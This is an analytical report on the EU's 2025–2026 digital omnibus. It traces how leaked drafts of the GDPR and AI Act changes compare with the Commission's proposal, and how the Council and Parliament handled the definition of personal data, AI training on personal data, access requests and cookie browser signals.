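The leak also reached general news readers through DW's *EU plans to ease GDPR laws and AI constraints in major shift* (2025). The article, published on the eve of the launch, based its preview on the leaked document and credited netzpolitik.org, which it called an "advocacy site", with publishing it first.

### From the leak to the official proposal

The Commission presented a text that differed from the drafts in several places. noyb and Bodoky described the leaked versions, and the Frankfurt School later commented on the official one. Together with the proposals themselves, their accounts show what became of six provisions:

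| Provision | Leaked draft | Official proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Depends on whether the company holding the data can identify the person | Same approach | Kept |
| Sensitive data | Special protection only for data that "directly reveal" a trait such as an illness | No such limit | Dropped |
| Access requests | Limited to data protection purposes | Limits on requests that a company can show to be abusive | Kept in substance |
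| Tracking cookies | Allowed on any GDPR ground, with a right to object | Consent remains the rule | Dropped |
| AI training | Can count as a legitimate interest | Can count as a legitimate interest | Kept |
| Supervision of AI (AI omnibus) | Central role for the Commission's AI Office, including for very large platforms | Same approach | Kept |

The delay of the high-risk duties may have been a late addition to the AI omnibus. Bodoky's summary of the leaked draft, from 12 November, doesn't mention it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), writing two days after the launch, put the new timetable first among the changes to the AI Act. But Bodoky's summary was short and could have left the delay out.

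### Did publicity change the text?

noyb thinks it did, at least in part. In an analysis of 1 December, noyb wrote that the Commission had removed some heavily criticised changes "in an effort to ease the opposition", while it "snuck in" others. The order of events supports this. Critics attacked the narrower protection for sensitive data and the looser cookie rule in public, and both were gone when the Commission presented its proposal.

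However, the order of events would look the same if the objections had come from inside the Commission. Its departments were still commenting on the draft, and its lawyers could see the legal problem with sensitive data. As noyb pointed out, the narrower wording would have conflicted with a Council of Europe data protection convention that 55 countries have ratified. noyb also reported early signs that far-reaching changes would hold up the package in Parliament, which gave the Commission a practical reason to drop the most contentious ones. noyb had led much of the criticism, so it is not a neutral judge of the matter.

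Public criticism alone was not enough to get a provision removed. noyb objected just as strongly to the new definition of personal data, the limits on access requests and the rule on AI training, and the Commission kept all three. The Commission may have dropped the provisions it needed least. It could partly justify the definition by citing the court ruling, and the rule on AI training was closely tied to the package's purpose, whereas the cookie rule mainly concerned online advertising. No published record of the Commission's reasons confirms this, so the evidence supports at most the conclusion that publicity probably contributed to the two removals.

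Accounts of the leaked draft continued to circulate after the text had changed. In March 2026, the Frankfurt School pointed out that, contrary to earlier press reports, the Commission was not proposing a mere opt-out for tracking cookies.

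## The proposed changes to data protection law

netzpolitik.org explained the official version of the data omnibus in an FAQ and followed it through 2026, while the member states struck out some provisions and later restored one of the most disputed. None of it is law yet.

### When coded data are personal

Data are personal under the GDPR if someone can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The Commission wants to consider only the means of the company that holds the data. If that company cannot reasonably identify anyone, the data would not be personal for it, even if another company could.

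The EU's Court of Justice came close to this position in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told them about this recipient. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected. The Court held that coded data are personal for a recipient only if it can reasonably identify the people concerned. But the SRB's duty to name the recipient depended on its own position when it collected the comments, and it knew who had written them.

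Suppose that firm A, an online shop, sends coded customer records to firm B, which wants them for its own market research. A keeps the key. The records remain personal data for A, now and under the proposal, so A needs a legal ground for sending them and must tell its customers who receives them. B's duties depend on what it can find out:

| Situation | What B owes the customers now | Under the Commission's proposal |
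|---|---|---|
| B cannot reasonably identify them | Nothing under the GDPR | The same |
| B can identify them, for example by matching postcodes and birth dates with its own files | All the usual duties, such as having a legal ground, informing them and answering access requests | The same |
| B cannot identify them but passes the records to firm C, which can | At least a legal ground for passing them on | Apparently nothing; the duties fall on C |

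The proposal thus departs from the case law mainly in the third situation. The Court has said that data can be indirectly personal for a company that passes them to someone able to identify the people. Under the Commission's text, the data would not become personal for B just because a possible later recipient could identify the people. A data broker could use this to trade in coded records with few duties of its own.

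One practical argument for looking at each company separately is that B can hardly write to customers whose names it doesn't know. Companies also have more reason to use codes if doing so reduces their duties. But the customers may never learn that B has their records, and an authority would have to establish what B can find out before it could enforce anything. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which they thought went beyond the Court's rulings. The British technology lawyers' society SCL summarised the opinion in *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

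The member states left the definition unchanged, but Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that under the draft of 2 October, pseudonymised data could still count as non-personal for certain recipients, with added security measures. B's position would then be roughly the same as under the Court's ruling. Ströbele Romero also correctly reported that the Commission's original plan would exempt pseudonymised data in some circumstances. Rudl (2026) omitted that qualification in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although A's copy of the records would have stayed under the GDPR in every case.

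### A blanket permission for AI training?

AI developers can already rely on legitimate interest to train on personal data. Dachwitz (2026) acknowledged in *Datenschützer warnen vor Pauschalerlaubnis für KI-Training* that even the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, has said that training can be legal without consent. The developer must still weigh its interest against those of the people in the data, and lawyers disagree about how often it would win. Dachwitz cited a guest article for the site by the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch, who thinks the opacity of AI systems already counts against the companies because nobody knows where the data may resurface.

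The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which developing and operating an AI system could count as a legitimate interest. A forum that wanted to train a chatbot on its users' old posts would no longer have to show that this aim was legitimate, but it would still have to show that the users' interests did not outweigh its own. The proposal also required safeguards and gave people an unconditional right to object.

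Cyprus, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2026, deleted the article. Ireland, its successor, restored it on 3 September as Article 88bis. On 21 September, Dachwitz reported noyb's view that companies could soon use personal data for AI across the board, without consent or weighing interests case by case. Schrems called this the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. He also said the article could permit AI for manipulation, disinformation or killer drones.

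The drone example is exaggerated, because an unlawful aim cannot be a legitimate interest and other laws, including the AI Act's bans, would still apply. The wider warning is harder to judge. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's article refers to the GDPR's ordinary provision on legitimate interest, which includes the balancing test. In *KI* (2026), the statement on which Dachwitz's article is based, noyb predicts that the test would favour AI in almost every case. Authorities and courts would decide that, but a law that singles out AI would give companies a better argument than they have now.

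noyb is more convincing on the safeguards. In noyb's *AI* (2026), published after the Council had agreed its position, it points out that the article merely refers to a right to object and to organisational duties that apply anyway. The existing right is weaker than the one the Commission offered. People must give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. If noyb's account is complete, the member states have approved the Commission's permission without its most useful protection.

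Supporters argue that the article would help European AI companies. Dachwitz attributes this view to Germany, and Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative and one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, makes a similar argument. Ströbele Romero reported her as saying that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. noyb replies that the largest American companies would gain most, because they already hold the most data and have the money to exploit it. Both effects are likely, since a small developer would save on legal advice and run less risk of a lawsuit, but the same rule would cover decades of data held by Google and Meta.

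Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies. Spain, which also objected, wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data, and to anonymise it.

The campaign group LobbyControl attributes the article's return to lobbying. Duffy and co-author Bram Vranken quote an unpublished March 2026 email from Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries. Ruby had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and asked a Danish official for time to discuss it. They also report that many of the industry's main arguments reappeared in the Irish text. The email is good evidence that Meta was worried and sought access, but it doesn't show that Meta changed any government's mind. Germany had already asked for easier rules on AI training in its October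 2025 paper. The researchers see lobbying behind the German position too, and mention that Wildberger, the German digital minister, gave a speech praising OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a month before that paper.

### Sensitive data in training sets

Legitimate interest alone does not justify processing sensitive data, and a developer who copies millions of web pages will inevitably collect some, for instance from a forum where patients discuss their illnesses. Besides explicit consent, the developer may currently be able to rely on an exception for information that the patients have clearly made public themselves.

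The Commission would add an exception for developing and operating AI. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent the system from revealing it or using it in its answers.

The Commission has a reasonable case, because no filter catches every sensitive sentence and a strict reading of the present rule could make most large language models illegal. But developers would initially decide for themselves what effort is disproportionate. Removing one patient's posts from a finished model may mean retraining it, so a company that filtered carelessly at the start could have a strong excuse for leaving them in. netzpolitik.org paid less attention to this exception than to legitimate interest. Rudl's article on the Council position has a subheading about AI training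 with sensitive data, but the text below it is mainly about personal data in general.

### Access requests and the Uber drivers

A company can currently refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it can prove that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission would also let companies refuse or charge for requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. To reject a request as excessive, a company would only have to show reasonable grounds to believe it is.

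The Commission is targeting real abuses. Some people make a request hoping the company will mishandle it so they can demand compensation, and others offer to withdraw a request in exchange for money. Small firms in particular may pay to end the matter. But the wording could also apply to requests like the one in noyb's overtime example.

Turki reported in November 2026 on a study of this risk by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. Because the Commission had not done a full impact assessment, the pair examined how four past cases might have turned out under the proposed rules. In each case, workers had won in court or an authority had acted against misuse of data at work.

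In one case, six Uber drivers wanted to know how the platform's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used their ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to hand over certain personal data and to explain some of their automated decisions. The study concludes that the drivers would have had a harder time under the Commission's proposal, because the companies could have argued that the drivers were misusing the right of access to collect evidence. Workers might have to make narrower requests, challenge refusals or pay a lawyer to obtain records from their employer.

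Another case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown any meaningful human involvement in the decision. The GDPR allows some fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, but the fact that a human could have decided equally well can currently count against a company. Under the Commission's proposal, that fact alone would not be decisive. Uber could then have argued more easily that it needed automated fraud detection, but the drivers could still have demanded a human review.

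The study shows convincingly how employers could use the new wording, but not how often they would succeed. It covers only cases that had gone against the companies, so it could identify losses for workers but no benefits for firms that receive abusive requests. A trade union institute also has an interest in the matter. Turki writes in the subheading that the burden of proof shifts to employees. This overstates the legal change, since the company would still have to justify a refusal, though in practice a worker who gets no answer has to start the dispute. The finding on automated decisions may also matter less now, because the member states' first compromise seemed to have removed that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

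### Browser signals instead of cookie banners

Websites need consent before they store or read cookies on a device, unless the cookie is necessary for a service the user has asked for, which is why most sites show a banner. The Commission proposed letting users set their choice once, for example in the browser, and requiring websites to respect it. A site could not ask again for at least six months after a refusal.

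netzpolitik.org treated this as the exception in an otherwise harmful package. In September, Rudl (2026), in *Neues Bündnis will das Ende der Cookie-Banner einläuten*, reported on a new coalition called "Kill the Cookie Banner", which includes noyb, EDRi and the consumer group BEUC. Cláudio Teixeira of BEUC called the signals the only part of the omnibus that really aimed to make consumers' lives simpler. Earlier attempts failed because they were voluntary. Many browsers supported a signal called "Do Not Track", but the advertising industry ignored it. A newer one, Global Privacy Control, is legally binding in several US states, including California.

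The Commission estimates that Europeans could save almost 200 million hours a year, worth around €500 million. That is less than half an hour per person, valued at about €2.50 an hour, which looks cautious. The time saving is less certain, because the proposal exempts media companies from having to obey the signals and news sites could keep showing banners.

The advertising industry and several governments opposed the plan. Germany and France warned of damage to the European economy, and Germany wanted the Commission to assess the effects first. The concern has some basis, since many free websites depend on advertising and most users would probably refuse tracking if they could do so once for all sites. This also means that part of the industry's income depends on making refusal tedious.

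In October the Council rejected the browser signals. It wants to add audience measurement and device security to the list of purposes that need no consent, which already includes services the user has requested. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports two further purposes, both for advertising. They are measuring ads that depend on a page's content and limiting how often someone sees the same ad. Limiting how often an ad appears generally requires the site to recognise a returning device. Rudl therefore expects fewer banners but somewhat easier tracking. Sites would also have to wait four months before asking for consent again, longer than the three months Germany wanted but shorter than the Commission's six.

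### The reform that Schrems would accept

In the interview with Dachwitz of December 2025, Schrems placed himself in a very small camp between those who want only better enforcement and those who want to dismantle the GDPR. Like his agreement with Voss in March, the reform outlined in *Beim Datenschutz ist Deutschland inzwischen dem Silicon Valley näher als dem Rest* would mean lighter duties for smaller firms and stricter ones for large data corporations. Schrems was willing to discuss which administrative duties are necessary, but he saw hardly any room to cut people's rights, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights itself mentions consent, access to one's data and the rule that companies may use data only for specified purposes. In his view, the GDPR is already close to the minimum the Charter requires.

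This argument is stronger against some parts of the omnibus than others. The Charter guarantees people access to data about them, so any new limit on that right would have to be proportionate. But it allows the use of data with consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law", so it does not rule out legitimate interest as a basis for AI training. The browser signals would fit Schrems's approach well because they make an existing right easier to use.

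Business groups complain instead that the member states have already cut too much from the package. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat from the GDPR changes a step in entirely the wrong direction. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a letter published in June, asked governments to take more time and not to put speed before competitiveness.

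### The Council's position and the pause in Parliament

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Her description is fair for the definition of personal data, which stays the same, but harder to defend for AI training.

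noyb wrote that the Council had approved the AI article with German support, while Rudl reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position as a whole. Both can be true, because Germany wanted the AI article but was unhappy with other parts. A few weeks earlier, Germany had delayed a vote to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Observers considered the proposal unrealistic, according to Ströbele Romero, and even some of Germany's allies did not support it.

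Parliament is further from agreement. Salla, a former head of Meta's EU affairs office, wants "a real deregulation agenda". Marina Kaljurand, the Estonian Social Democrat who shares responsibility for the file, rejects any compromise on data protection. By October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments and aimed to finish Parliament's position in February 2027.

That date now looks doubtful. On 7 December, Svenskt Näringsliv reported that the talks in Parliament had paused after a dispute within the European People's Party, the largest group, to which Salla belongs. The confederation is itself lobbying on the file and has proposed seven amendments with its Nordic counterparts. The trilogue cannot begin until Parliament has a position.
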